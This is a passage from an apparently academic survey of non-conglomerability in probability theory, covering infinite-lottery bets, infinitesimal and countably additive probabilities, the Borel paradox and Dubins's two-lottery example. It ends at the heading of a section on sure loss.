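### Finitely many cells

Suppose a partition has k cells, all with positive probability, and the agent prefers act A to act B given each of them. Let D be the utility of A minus the utility of B. The overall expectation of D is a weighted average:

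E(D) = P(cell 1) × E(D given cell 1) + … + P(cell k) × E(D given cell k)

Every number on the right is positive, so the total is positive and the agent prefers A overall. The proof also works with infinitesimal probabilities. If a cell has probability ε and A is better by 5 units there, the cell adds 5ε to the total, which is still positive.

We can also prove this without numbers. If we start with act B and replace it with A one cell at a time, each replacement is an improvement by the independence axiom. After k replacements, the agent has A in every cell, so by transitivity it prefers A to B.

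This second proof does not extend to infinitely many cells, because after any finite number of replacements, B is still in place in infinitely many of them. Transitivity connects only the two ends of a finite chain, and no finite chain of these replacements leads from B to A.

Theories of rational betting differ on whether to require conglomerability. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig 2009) compares several theories that descend from de Finetti's. De Finetti's test of coherence considers only finitely many bets at a time, so it permits failures of conglomerability in infinite partitions. P. M. Williams's 1975 extension of the test to conditional bets and imprecise probabilities also permits them, but Peter Walley's later theory does not.

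### A bet on floors and room numbers

Suppose a building has infinitely many floors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each floor has infinitely many rooms, numbered the same way. The agent is in one of the rooms and has no reason to favour any floor, room number or individual room. A bet pays 1 unit if the agent's room number is higher than its floor number, and otherwise costs 1 unit. This is the result in one corner of the building:

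| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Floor 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Floor 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Floor 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the agent is on floor 3, the bet loses in rooms 1, 2 and 3 and wins in every other room. Three rooms out of infinitely many have zero or infinitesimal probability, so the bet is worth about 1 unit and the agent should accept it. The same is true of every other floor, since floor m has only m losing rooms.

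If instead the agent's room number is 3, the bet wins on floors 1 and 2 and loses on all the others. It is now worth about −1 unit, so the agent should refuse it. Again, this is true of every room number n, since the bet wins on only n − 1 floors.

No overall preference agrees with both partitions. Accepting the bet goes against the agent's preference given every room number, refusing it goes against the agent's preference given every floor, and being indifferent goes against both.

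Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, attribute this kind of example to the mathematician Paul Lévy. DiBella (2018), in *The Qualitative Paradox of Non-Conglomerability*, notes that it builds on an earlier example by de Finetti.

### Which assumptions produce the conflict?

The argument uses four assumptions:

- Given any floor, the agent considers the rooms on it equally likely, and given any room number, it considers the floors equally likely.
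- The agent has preferences given each floor and each room number, even if these have probability zero.
- Probabilities add up correctly for finitely many exclusive events.
- The agent accepts a bet at even stakes if its probability of winning is 1 or infinitely close to 1, and refuses if its probability of losing is that high.

All the numerical systems satisfy the third assumption, and agents that use them to maximize expected utility satisfy the fourth. The systems differ on the first two:

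| System | Can the rooms on a floor be equally likely? | Are there preferences given a whole floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Countably additive real probabilities | No | Yes, if the floor has positive probability |
| Popper functions that cover every group of rooms | Yes | Yes |
| NAP | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern's system with a single ε | Yes, within finite groups | No |
| Lexicographic lists | Only if every room has probability zero at every level | Yes, if some function in the list gives the floor positive probability |

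Countable additivity prevents the conflict by ruling out the fair lottery on each floor. Popper functions and NAP satisfy all four assumptions, so they produce the conflict.

Lexicographic lists can also produce this contradiction, even though they can't rank an individual room as more probable than an impossible event. The first function in the list can give every floor and every room number probability zero. After it, the list can contain one function for each floor and one for each room number. Each of these later functions spreads its probability evenly over the rooms on its floor or the rooms with its number, so every room has probability zero. If the agent learns that it is on floor 3, it deletes every function except the one for floor 3, which gives the bet probability 1 of winning.

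Halpern's system gives no probability to "I am on floor 3", but a simpler bet causes a conflict there too. Take a single row of rooms, and a bet that pays 1 unit if the agent's room number is even and costs 1 unit if it is odd. We can divide the row into groups of three in two ways:

| Partition | Cells | Probability of an even number in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| One odd room and two even rooms | {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, … | 2/3 |
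| One even room and two odd rooms | {2, 1, 3}, {4, 5, 7}, {6, 9, 11}, … | 1/3 |

Every room appears exactly once in each partition. The agent accepts the bet given any cell in the top row and refuses it given any cell in the bottom row. To have these preferences, it only needs to consider three rooms equally likely when it learns that it is in one of them. Such comparisons were the original reason for wanting a ranking of rare hypotheses. The agent doesn't need a probability for "my room number is even", or any overall preference about the bet.

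### Why infinitesimals don't remove the conflict

Even though infinitesimals give every floor a positive probability, the overall value of the bet isn't an average of its values on the floors, as it would be in the finite case. To see why, suppose we use NAP and build its probabilities from square samples of the building. The Nth sample contains the first N rooms on each of the first N floors.

On floor m of this sample, the bet loses in m rooms and wins in N − m, so its average value there is 1 − 2m/N. If N is 1,000, the bet is worth 0.998 on floor 1, 0 on floor 500 and −0.8 on floor 900. The average over all 1,000 floors is −0.001, or −1/N.

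In the hyperreal model, we replace N with the infinite number H. Given floor m, the bet is worth 1 − 2m/H, which is positive for every floor in the building. But the bet is worth −1/H overall, so the agent refuses it.

The law of total probability still holds in this model, so the overall value is an average, but it is taken over all the floors from 1 to H, most of which have infinite numbers. These infinite-numbered floors correspond to the upper floors of the finite samples, such as the middle or top floor, which get higher as the samples grow. The bet has a negative value only on floors above the middle, and the agent could not be on any of them.

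Mathematicians call a partition of the model "internal" if it comes from a sequence of partitions of the finite samples. The law of total probability holds for internal partitions, including the one into floors 1 to H. But the floors that are really in the building, 1, 2, 3 and so on, don't form an internal group. If they did, the remaining floors, which have infinite numbers, would also form one, and it would have a lowest member, because any non-empty group of floors in a finite sample has one. But there is no lowest floor with an infinite number, because if K is infinite, so is K − 1.

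Changing the shape of the samples only changes which partition conflicts with the agent's overall preference. Suppose each sample contains N floors with N² rooms on each. The bet then loses in N(N + 1)/2 of the N³ rooms, a share that shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the agent accepts it overall. The agent also accepts it given any particular floor, but rejects it given any particular room number.

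Infinitesimals do prevent one kind of conflict. With real-valued probabilities, an act that pays £1/n in each room n ties overall with an act that pays nothing, though it is better given every room. With NAP, an act that is better in every room is better in every finite sample, and so better overall. The agent in the building can therefore rely on dominance when the cells of the partition are single rooms, but not when they are floors.

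### How widespread is the problem?

Schervish and colleagues prove that some conflict is unavoidable for almost any probability function that isn't countably additive. They start from a theorem that every finitely additive probability function is a unique mixture of two parts:

P = α × (countably additive part) + β × (purely finitely additive part), where α + β = 1

A purely finitely additive function has no countably additive component. The fair lottery on rooms is an example, so it has β = 1. If we toss a fair coin to choose between that lottery and a countably additive one, the combined lottery has β = 1/2.

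β limits the size of the conflict. If the overall probability of a proposition is higher than its probability given every cell of a countable partition by at least some fixed amount, that amount can't be more than β. The same limit applies if the overall probability is lower. An agent with β = 0.01 could therefore value a ticket that pays £100 if the proposition is true at most about £1 more overall than it does given every cell.

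They also prove that the conflict can get as close to this limit as we like, if three conditions hold:

- The function assigns a probability to every countable union of events that have probabilities, and to the complement of each such event.
- β is greater than zero.
- The function has infinitely many different values.

The cells in their proof all have positive real probability, so the agent's preferences within the cells can contradict its overall preferences without the agent ranking any rare hypotheses.

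The single row of rooms gives an example. Suppose the agent's credence that its room number is a multiple of 8 is 1/8, and similarly for other powers of 2. Sort the multiples of 8 by the highest power of 2 that divides them:

- 8, 24, 40, … have probability 1/16.
- 16, 48, 80, … have probability 1/32.
- 32, 96, 160, … have probability 1/64, and so on.

We now add one of the remaining rooms to each group, so that room 1 joins the first group, room 2 the second, and so on through all the rooms whose numbers aren't multiples of 8. Every room is now in exactly one cell.

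A ticket that pays £100 if the agent's room number is not a multiple of 8 is worth £87.50. But each cell contains only one winning room, which has probability zero, while the cell has positive probability. So the ticket is worth nothing given any cell. If it costs £50, the agent buys it overall but would refuse it given any cell. With multiples of 1,024 instead of 8, the ticket is worth about £99.90 overall and still nothing given any cell.

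The ordinary ratio formula gives all of these conditional probabilities. So an agent that avoided infinitesimals and never considered what to do given an event of probability zero would still face the conflict.

The third condition excludes functions with finitely many values, such as one that gives every group of rooms a probability of 0 or 1. Such functions can't give positive probability to infinitely many cells of a partition. Schervish and colleagues prove the same result for these functions if every set has a probability and the conditional probabilities form a Popper function under which only contradictions are impossible.

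These theorems guarantee a conflict in some partition, but not in any particular one. Suppose an agent is certain that its room number is the same as its floor number, but has no idea what that number is. Given that it is on floor 7, it is certain that it is in room 7, and vice versa. Its overall probabilities then lie within the range of its conditional probabilities in both the floor and room-number partitions, even though each floor has probability zero. The agent with no reason to favour any room can't avoid the conflict this way, because it considers the rooms on floor 7 equally likely.

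Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite collection of partitions, some purely finitely additive functions are conglomerable in all of them. They also show that mixing two functions that are conglomerable in a partition can produce one that isn't. An agent that divides its credence between two theories could therefore have a conflict that neither theory would produce alone.

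Savage's theory of rational preference doesn't rule out these conflicts. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that his first six axioms guarantee only finite additivity, so an agent who satisfies them can have non-conglomerable probabilities. Since Savage assigns a probability to every set of states and his probability functions take infinitely many values, the theorem above applies to every agent who satisfies his axioms and whose probabilities aren't countably additive. If such an agent has the same preference within every cell of a finite partition, they also have it overall, but this doesn't always hold for infinite partitions.

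Some methods in statistics have the same problem. Under a rule proposed by the statistician Bruce Hill, the previous observations divide the number line into intervals, and the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of them, including the two unbounded ones at the ends. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) lists this rule among those that are finitely additive and can fail to be conglomerable.

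### Countable additivity and larger partitions

Countable additivity doesn't guarantee agreement when there are too many cells to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land at any number from 0 up to but not including 1. Pair each number x below 0.1 with 0.1 + 9x, so that 0.02 goes with 0.28. Every number is then in exactly one pair.

The dart has a 0.9 probability of landing at 0.1 or above. But if the agent considers the two numbers in each pair equally likely, this probability is only 1/2 given any pair. The conflict doesn't depend on giving up countable additivity, since the dart's uniform distribution is countably additive.

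Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane later extended their theorem to cases of this kind in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016). Here κ is an uncountably infinite number, and κ-additivity extends the sum rule to uncountable collections of events, up to a size that depends on κ. The dart's distribution violates the extended rule for a large enough κ, because each point has probability zero but all the points together have probability 1.

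By the theorem, every probability function that isn't κ-additive has conditional probabilities that fail to be conglomerable in some partition with at most κ cells. The theorem requires that enough sets have probabilities and that κ isn't "weakly inaccessible", a kind of very large infinite number whose existence can't be proved in standard set theory.

The theorem also uses de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, in which the probability given an event doesn't depend on the partition the event belongs to. In Kolmogorov's theory it can, and for the pairs above his theory gives the higher number a probability of 0.9, which agrees with the overall probability.

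### Does the conflict need numbers?

An agent that only compares hypotheses could hope to avoid the conflict, since it has no numerical average to get wrong. DiBella's 2018 paper shows that it can't. He considers comparisons of the form "A given B is at least as likely as C given D", and uses axioms that the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed in 1940. In terms of the building, his main premises are:

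- **Certainty:** a certainty is at least as likely as anything else. A proposition is as likely as a certainty only if the condition entails it.
- **Order:** comparisons are transitive, and every proposition is at least as likely as itself. If A is at least as likely as B, "not B" is at least as likely as "not A".
- **Composition and decomposition:** comparisons behave as if the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities held.
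- **Subdivision:** suppose we divide each of two propositions into n exclusive parts. The likeliest part of one, given the whole of it, is at least as likely as the least likely part of the other, given the whole of that.
- **Fairness:** all the floors are equally likely, and so are all the room numbers.
- **Independence:** learning the floor doesn't make any room number more or less likely, and learning the room number doesn't do this for any floor.

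DiBella notes that he doesn't need to assume independence. In this example, it is enough to assume that the rooms on each floor are equally likely given that floor, and that the floors are equally likely given each room number.

Instead of the numbers 1/2 and 1/3, DiBella compares hypotheses with being in a particular room, given that the agent is in one of two or three equally likely rooms. We can use these comparisons to prove the conflict for the same bet:

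1. Take floor 5, where the bet loses in rooms 1 to 5. Given that the agent is in one of rooms 1 to 10 on this floor, winning is as likely as one of two equally likely rooms. The rest of the floor contains only winning rooms, so given the whole floor, winning is at least that likely. The same argument works for every floor.
2. Take room number 5, where the bet wins on floors 1 to 4. Given that the agent is on one of floors 1 to 12, winning is as likely as one of three equally likely rooms. The remaining floors all lose, so given room number 5, winning is at most that likely. This also holds for every other room number.
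3. If the agent's overall comparison agreed with every floor, winning would be at least as likely as one of two equally likely rooms. If it also agreed with every room number, winning would be at most as likely as one of three.
4. By transitivity, one of three equally likely rooms would then be at least as likely as one of two, which contradicts the axioms.

So the agent's overall comparison must disagree with at least one of the partitions. Koopman's system also contains an axiom that extends agreement from the two cells of a partition to the overall comparison, but the proof doesn't use it.

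The premises are consistent with one another. If we use NAP with square samples and compare the resulting conditional probabilities, the comparisons satisfy every premise. So the argument can't show that a fair lottery over the whole building is contradictory.

DiBella doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of hypotheses. The agent might therefore have no opinion about whether winning is more likely overall than one of two equally likely rooms. This is still a failure of agreement, because the agent has an opinion given every floor but none overall. It seems less troubling, though, than having the opposite opinion, and an agent that can't tell how its floor and room number were chosen has a good reason to suspend judgement.

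DiBella argues that the conflict is stranger for comparative confidence than for numerical probabilities. It resembles a failure of proof by cases, the rule that a conclusion is true if it follows from each of several cases that together cover every possibility. De Finetti thought the resemblance was superficial, but he understood probabilities as betting ratios. DiBella thinks the resemblance is harder to dismiss if confidence is a real state of mind.

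The comparison with logic has limits. A conclusion that follows from every case is true whichever case is actual, but an agent doesn't yet have the confidence it would have after learning its floor. Before it learns its floor, it knows just as well what each room number would support. Someone who says that its preferences given the floors should decide the matter therefore needs a reason to ignore its preferences given the room numbers.

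The agent can't keep all its conditional preferences and also make its overall preference agree with them in every partition. For the bet on even numbers, this follows from two assumptions. The agent treats any three rooms as equally likely when it learns that it is in one of them, and it chooses by expected utility given that information. The argument doesn't require regularity or a complete ranking. But the two assumptions don't determine whether the agent should accept the bet overall.

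## Can the conflict across partitions be avoided?

An agent can avoid the conflict only by giving up one of the assumptions that produce it. It could refuse to treat infinitely many rooms as equally likely, let its credence given an event depend on which partition the event belongs to, or have no credence given most events of probability zero. Alternatively, it could accept the conflict and require its preferences to agree only in finite partitions.

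### Requiring countable additivity

If an agent's probabilities are real numbers and countably additive, its preferences about bets never conflict in a countable partition. The cells' probabilities then add up to 1, so the overall value of a bet is a weighted average of its values in the cells, just as with finitely many cells.

The rule prevents the agent from treating all the rooms as equally likely, which is why de Finetti rejected it. He found it strange that a "formal axiom" should forbid this instead of being neutral, when it allows uniform distributions over finite sets and intervals.

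The problem also arises when the probabilities are unequal. *Against countable additivity*, a blog post, describes infinitely many rocks on a slope. Concrete holds rock 1 in place, rock 2 is slightly looser, rock 3 is looser still, and so on. Exactly one rock has rolled down. Since the later rocks are looser, it would be odd to think that the fallen rock is more likely to be among the first million than the second million. But countable additivity requires that, for some large enough N, the fallen rock is more likely to be among the first N rocks than the next N.

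Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, doubts that rationality requires anyone to treat all whole numbers alike. One of his examples is 2^77,232,917 − 1, the largest known prime when he was writing. It has over 23 million digits, and hardly anyone would have picked it before its discovery. This is a good point about numbers that people choose, but room numbers are only labels, and the agent has no evidence that a person chose its room.

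Defenders of countable additivity often point to the theorems that depend on it, including some about how an agent's credences converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) weakens this argument by constructing probability functions that violate the rule and still converge to the truth. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) notes that Kolmogorov himself wrote that it is "almost impossible to elucidate" the rule's empirical meaning.

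### Why stop at countable additivity?

Opponents of countable additivity also object that the arguments for it, if they worked, would support the same sum rule for uncountable collections, and then no dart could be equally likely to land at every point of an interval. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* gives two arguments that are meant to support the rule for countable collections but not for uncountable ones.

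One argument is about betting. An agent with zero credence in every room should be willing to sell a £1 ticket on any room for any positive price. Suppose it sells the ticket on room 1 for 25p, the one on room 2 for 12.5p, and so on, halving each time. It collects 50p in total but has to pay out £1 whichever room it is in. This doesn't work against an agent with zero credence in every landing point of a dart, because any positive prices for uncountably many tickets have an infinite sum. That agent would face a sure loss only if it sold tickets for nothing, and Easwaran assumes that an agent accepts only bets it considers strictly favourable.

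*Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) replies that the argument extends beyond countable additivity if the agent also accepts conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition is false. An agent with countably additive probabilities can still have a conflict in an uncountable partition, and there is then an infinite set of bets that it considers favourable but that together guarantee it a loss.

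Easwaran's other argument uses his comparative principle, on which no probability function gives every cell of a partition a higher probability than another probability function does. The fair infinite lottery violates this principle when compared with a lottery in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the number of tosses determines the winning room. Room n has probability 1/2^n in the coin lottery and zero in the fair one. If each room's ticket had a different owner, every owner would prefer the coin lottery, even though both lotteries have exactly one winner. Nobody doubts that the coin lottery is possible, so Easwaran concludes that the fair lottery doesn't have genuine probabilities. Giving each room an infinitesimal probability doesn't help, since an infinitesimal is also smaller than 1/2^n for every n. Pruss originally used the comparison to argue against infinitesimal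 probabilities.

The same thing happens whenever countable additivity fails. If the cells' probabilities add up to only 0.9, we can make every cell more likely by giving half of the missing 0.1 to the first cell, a quarter to the second, and so on. We can't do this with uncountably many cells, because only countably many can have positive real probability, so the principle doesn't rule out the dart example.

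A defender of the fair lottery could reply that it favours some groups of owners. The winner is certain to be above room 1,000 in the fair lottery, but almost certain to be in room 1,000 or below in the coin lottery. Easwaran thinks this makes things worse, because the group above room 1,000 is less likely to contain the winner in the coin lottery even though each of its members is more likely to win.

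Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, show that this argument will not move anyone who already accepts the conflict. Suppose every cell has positive probability and an agent's credence in A is higher given each cell than it is overall. By Bayes' theorem:

P(cell given A) = P(cell) × P(A given cell) / P(A)

Every cell is then more likely given A than overall. The probabilities given A form a probability function, so the agent violates the comparative principle. So anyone who accepts a failure of conglomerability like this one has already rejected the principle.

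They also prove that the principle is strictly stronger than conglomerability. In one of their examples, the winning number comes from lottery a, the coin lottery, or lottery b, each with probability 1/2. The overall probability of n is 1/(2^n + 2), which is less than its probability of 1/2^n in the coin lottery. The coin lottery therefore makes every number more likely, and the principle fails. But the probability that lottery a was used, given n, is 1/2 + 1/2^n, which approaches 1/2 as n grows. The overall probability of 1/2 is therefore at the edge of the range of these conditional probabilities, which conglomerability allows. An agent would still consider an even-stakes bet on lottery a favourable given every number but neutral overall, so the stronger requirement is the one that matters if we care about preferences.

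The reply that bears most directly on rare hypotheses concerns agents that rank every possibility above the impossible. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a fair coin and a dart that lands at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1. They group the outcome "heads and y" in a cell with "tails and y/2" and "tails and y/2 + 1/2", so that every outcome is in exactly one cell. For example, "heads and 0.6" goes with "tails and 0.3" and "tails and 0.8". Each cell contains one heads outcome and two tails outcomes, so if such an agent considers all the landing points equally likely, whichever way the coin lands, it must consider every cell more likely given tails than given heads.

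If the comparative principle applies to rankings, it rules out this agent, even though the dart's distribution is countably additive. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the principle then allows only distributions that put all their probability on countably many possibilities. Easwaran could restrict the principle to real-valued probabilities, but then it would not cover the comparisons an agent needs to rank rare hypotheses.

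Their other objections seem less serious. In one, they show that no probability function on the sentences of ordinary propositional logic satisfies the principle. But the "partitions" in their proof are infinite collections of sentences that could all be false at once, so they don't cover every possibility. In another, they show that if enough sets have probabilities, countable additivity alone forces all the probability onto countably many possibilities. The usual response is to leave some sets without probabilities. Liu adds that whether we have to do this for sets of real numbers depends on which axioms of set theory we accept.

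### Howson's weaker rule

Colin Howson changed his mind about the fair lottery. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he argued that de Finetti had compelling reasons to reject countable additivity. *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), published after his death, rejects the lottery and proposes a weaker rule called C-minus, on which if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. His reason is that certainty should carry over from premises to whatever they entail. The fair lottery violates this rule because "I am not in room 1", "I am not in room 2" and so on each have probability 1, but together they entail that the agent is in no room at all.

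Howson wants the rule mainly because of an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the fair lottery or the coin lottery decided its room. Any number it might see on its door has probability zero under the fair lottery and positive probability under the coin lottery. So the agent knows that looking will make it certain that the fair lottery wasn't used, yet its credence in the fair lottery is now 1/2. Howson thinks this is very close to a contradiction, and under C-minus it is one. Each proposition of the form "if I am in room n, the fair lottery wasn't used" has probability 1, so their conjunction does too, and the conjunction entails that the fair lottery wasn't used.

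He stops at countable collections because the uncountable version would rule out all continuous distributions. He points out that we measure a quantity only to within some interval, and that an interval contains at most countably many non-overlapping smaller intervals. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

C-minus doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the agent gives room n a credence of 1/2^(n+1), which adds up to 1/2 over all the rooms, and spreads the other half as in a fair lottery. If it has no separate opinions about how it got its room, every possibility has positive probability. Only a certainty then has probability 1, so the agent satisfies C-minus trivially. But its probabilities aren't countably additive, so by the theorem of Schervish and colleagues, some partition produces a conflict.

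### Making conditional probability relative to a partition

Countable additivity still allows conflicts across uncountable partitions, such as the one that groups a dart's possible landing points into pairs. Kolmogorov's theory avoids these conflicts by letting the probability given an event depend on the partition that the event comes from.

The standard example is the Borel paradox. Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere on a sphere, so that the probability of a region is proportional to its area. The agent learns that the point lies on the great circle made up of the Greenwich meridian and the meridian opposite it. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

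Exactly half of the sphere's area is within 30 degrees of the equator, so a point chosen uniformly at random has probability 1/2 of being in that band. Every point is on some great circle through the poles, and nothing distinguishes one of these circles from another, so the probability of being in the band should be the same given each circle. By conglomerability, it must be 1/2. On each meridian, the probability density at latitude φ is ½ cos φ, which is highest at the equator and falls to zero at the poles.

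But a great circle looks the same all the way round, so the point could instead seem equally likely to be anywhere along its length. The parts within 30 degrees of the equator are two 60-degree arcs, which make up 120 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.

These answers come from approximating the circle in different ways. The region between two neighbouring meridians narrows from the equator to nothing at the poles, so more of its area is near the equator. The area of a thin band of constant width around the circle is spread evenly along its length. Both regions shrink to the same circle, but the conditional probabilities approach different limits. Easwaran describes another family of circles that gives a third answer. The table shows what each answer implies for a bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the point is within 30 degrees of the equator.

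| The circle is one of … | Probability within 30° of the equator | Bet at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| the great circles through the poles | 1/2 | Accept |
| the circles parallel to it | 1/3 | Refuse |
| the great circles through the two points where it crosses the equator | about 0.13 | Refuse |

Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero makes no sense. In his theory, the agent first specifies the partition, and its credences given the cells then agree with its overall credences. Easwaran notes that for countably additive probabilities about two random quantities, we can always find conditional probabilities that agree with the overall ones in this way when each cell fixes the value of one quantity.

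Making conditional probabilities relative to a partition helps only if the agent already accepts countable additivity. In the example with the multiples of 8, every cell had positive probability, so the ratio formula fixed the conditional probabilities regardless of which partition the cells came from.

The statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call the approach unacceptable because the agent learns the same thing in every row of the table. They argue that a statistician who learns that an event has occurred needs to know what to believe, whichever partition the event came from.

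Easwaran replies that evidence always comes from some set of alternatives, and that ignoring them leads to mistakes even in simple cases. Suppose two of three prisoners will be executed in the morning. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 has learned which name the guard would say. If the guard was equally likely to say either name when both of the others were going to die, prisoner 3's chance of survival is still 1/3. He would wrongly raise it to 1/2 if he reasoned only that two possible survivors remain. That reasoning treats "prisoner 1 will die" and "prisoner 2 will die" as the alternatives, but both can be true, so they aren't cells of a partition.

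This is a good answer when the agent knows where its evidence came from. An instrument that measures longitude gives the agent different evidence from one that measures distance from the plane of the circle, so the agent should price the bet differently depending on which was used. The answer is less convincing when no observation is involved. An agent choosing a plan in case the point is on the circle may have no reason to prefer any row of the table.

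### Leaving the conditional probability undefined

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, thinks that we usually shouldn't have these conditional probabilities. A circle is the same circle however we describe it, so probabilities conditional on it can't depend on the description, and the sphere example gives us no reason to choose one answer over the other. Each answer depends on a further requirement, such as symmetry along the circle, that we added ourselves.

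He makes a similar objection to Hájek's example of a dart that landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, where the probability of 1/4 seemed obviously to be 1/2. The square root of the dart's position is either 1/2 or about 0.87, and its probability density is higher at the larger value by a factor of √3. If we went by density, the probability of the smaller value would be about 0.37, even though the square root is 1/2 exactly when the dart landed on 1/4. We could insist that the members of any finite set of points are always equally likely, but then 1/2 and 9/10 would be equally likely given that the dart had hit one of them, even if the density had a very sharp peak at 1/2.

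This argument is weaker for the rooms. Changing the scale of a line changes the density at each point, but relabelling rooms does not change how many there are, so the comparison with finite buildings still supports 1/2.

Myrvold also worries that symmetries can conflict with countable additivity, or with one another, as they do in his discussion of a coin tossed every day forever. Suppose the agent learns that the dart landed on a rational number. If its new credences are still symmetrical under shifts along the line, each rational number must have probability zero. Since we can number the rational numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent's credences now match a fair infinite lottery, even if they were countably additive before.

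He allows exceptions when the situation itself picks out a partition. Suppose a ball lands at a random distance x from the left edge of a table 1 unit wide, and then a second ball lands at random. It's natural to say that the second ball has probability x of landing to the left of the first, even though each value of x has probability zero. Many statistical models are described in the same way. But Myrvold points out that we can describe the process without conditioning on exact values of x. For every interval, we can give the probability that the first ball lands in it and the second lands to the left of the first. For the left half of the table, this probability is 1/8.

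If these conditional probabilities are undefined, it's unclear what an agent should do when it learns a rare hypothesis. Myrvold argues that real agents don't learn such hypotheses, because an instrument has finitely many readings and a finite notebook can record only finitely many results. If the agent's instrument gives longitude to the nearest degree, the reading has positive probability, and the ratio formula makes the bet on the sphere worth 1/2. If the instrument indicates that the point is within one degree of the circle, the bet is worth about 1/3. Émile Borel gave much the same answer to his own paradox. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), he wanted the measurement described realistically enough to reveal a partition into events of positive probability.

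However, having finitely many readings doesn't guarantee that each has positive probability. Suppose a lamp lights up only in rooms 7 and 8. It has just two states, but the agent's probability of seeing it lit is zero. If there is any positive real probability that a faulty lamp would light up, an agent that sees the lamp lit should conclude that it is almost certainly faulty. If the agent is certain that the lamp works, its old credences don't determine its new ones. It has to adopt new credences without conditionalising, or decide in advance how to divide its credence between the two rooms. Myrvold would allow it to decide in advance, as long as it specifies which conditional probabilities it is adding.

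Myrvold's approach, combined with countable additivity, removes the conflict because the agent has conditional preferences only given events of positive probability. But the agent then has no credence in room 7 after learning "room 7 or room 8", and a ranking of rare hypotheses was useful because it supplied such credences. The approach also doesn't help an agent that keeps the fair lottery, since the multiples of 8 still produce a conflict.

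### Requiring agreement only in finite partitions

De Finetti kept the fair lottery and accepted the conflict. He thought such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. On this view, an agent that prefers one option to another given every cell of a partition is required to prefer it overall only when the partition has finitely many cells.

The limit is reasonable because agreement in a finite partition follows from requirements the agent already accepts, such as transitivity and independence, while agreement in an infinite partition needs a new assumption. De Finetti made the same point about bets. The argument that an agent must obey the usual probability axioms assumes that a combination of fair bets is fair, which he considered a reasonable approximation for a few small bets. He thought extending this assumption to infinitely many bets was circular, because it is justified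 only if countable additivity holds.

*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) also defends the finite limit. If an agent commits to prices for finitely many bets, we can use a finite calculation to find either a combination of bets that guarantees a loss or probabilities that fit the prices.

Howson considers the finite limit arbitrary, because probability theory routinely uses infinite combinations of events. Easwaran adds a problem about learning from evidence that changes an agent's credences in the cells of a partition without making it certain of any one cell. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, the usual one for such cases, the agent keeps its credences given each cell and averages them, weighted by its new credences in the cells. With infinitely many cells, this rule requires the kind of agreement that de Finetti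 gives up, so his followers would need a different rule.

Dubins's example shows both why the limit is attractive and what is wrong with it. Suppose the agent's door can display only the numbers 1 to 10 and "above 10". If the agent sees a number from 1 to 10, its credence in the fair lottery falls to zero. If it sees "above 10", its credence rises to 1024/1025, because the fair lottery always gives a number above 10 and the coin lottery does so only once in 1,024 times. These credences average exactly 1/2 when weighted by the probability of each display. The same is true if 10 is replaced by any other finite cutoff.

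If the door can display every number, de Finetti suggests that the agent bet on the coin lottery when the number is at or below some limit and on the fair lottery when it is higher. With a limit of 10, the agent bets correctly with probability 2047/2048. An agent that follows its conditional credences always bets on the coin lottery and is right only half the time. Howson agrees that de Finetti's strategy is sound, but thinks it hides the inconsistency instead of removing it.

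He has a point, because the strategy requires the agent to bet against the credences it will have after looking. In effect, the agent treats all the numbers above 10 as a single cell, even though it can see which number it has. Raising that limit improves its chance of being right, so for any limit there is a better one. The restriction to finite partitions is therefore a principled account of what follows from the agent's other commitments, but it doesn't settle how an agent that can read every number should use what it sees.

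## Does the conflict let the agent be exploited or make it avoid information?

Suppose an agent's preferences given every cell of a partition differ from its preferences overall. The agent then knows in advance that learning which cell is actual will change its preferences. A trader who deals with the agent before and after it learns this could profit from the change, and the agent might pay to avoid learning it. Dubins's example of the two lotteries leads to both results.

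### Two lotteries and one number

The agent has credence 1/2 in each lottery. Suppose the fair lottery gives every number the same infinitesimal probability ε, while the coin lottery gives number n a probability of 1/2^n as before. When the agent learns its number, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(fair lottery given n) = ε / (ε + 1/2^n) < 2^n × ε

If the number is 7, the agent's credence in the fair lottery falls from 1/2 to less than 128ε. If it is 20, the new credence is less than about 1,050,000ε. The new credence is infinitesimal whatever the number is.

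The agent's initial credence makes little difference. Even if it started out 99.9999 per cent sure of the fair lottery, seeing any number drawn would leave it almost certain of the coin lottery.

Every number has a positive real probability overall, because the coin lottery might have produced it. The agent can therefore condition on the number drawn using the ordinary ratio formula, and doesn't have to condition on a rare hypothesis to get this result.

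### A sure loss

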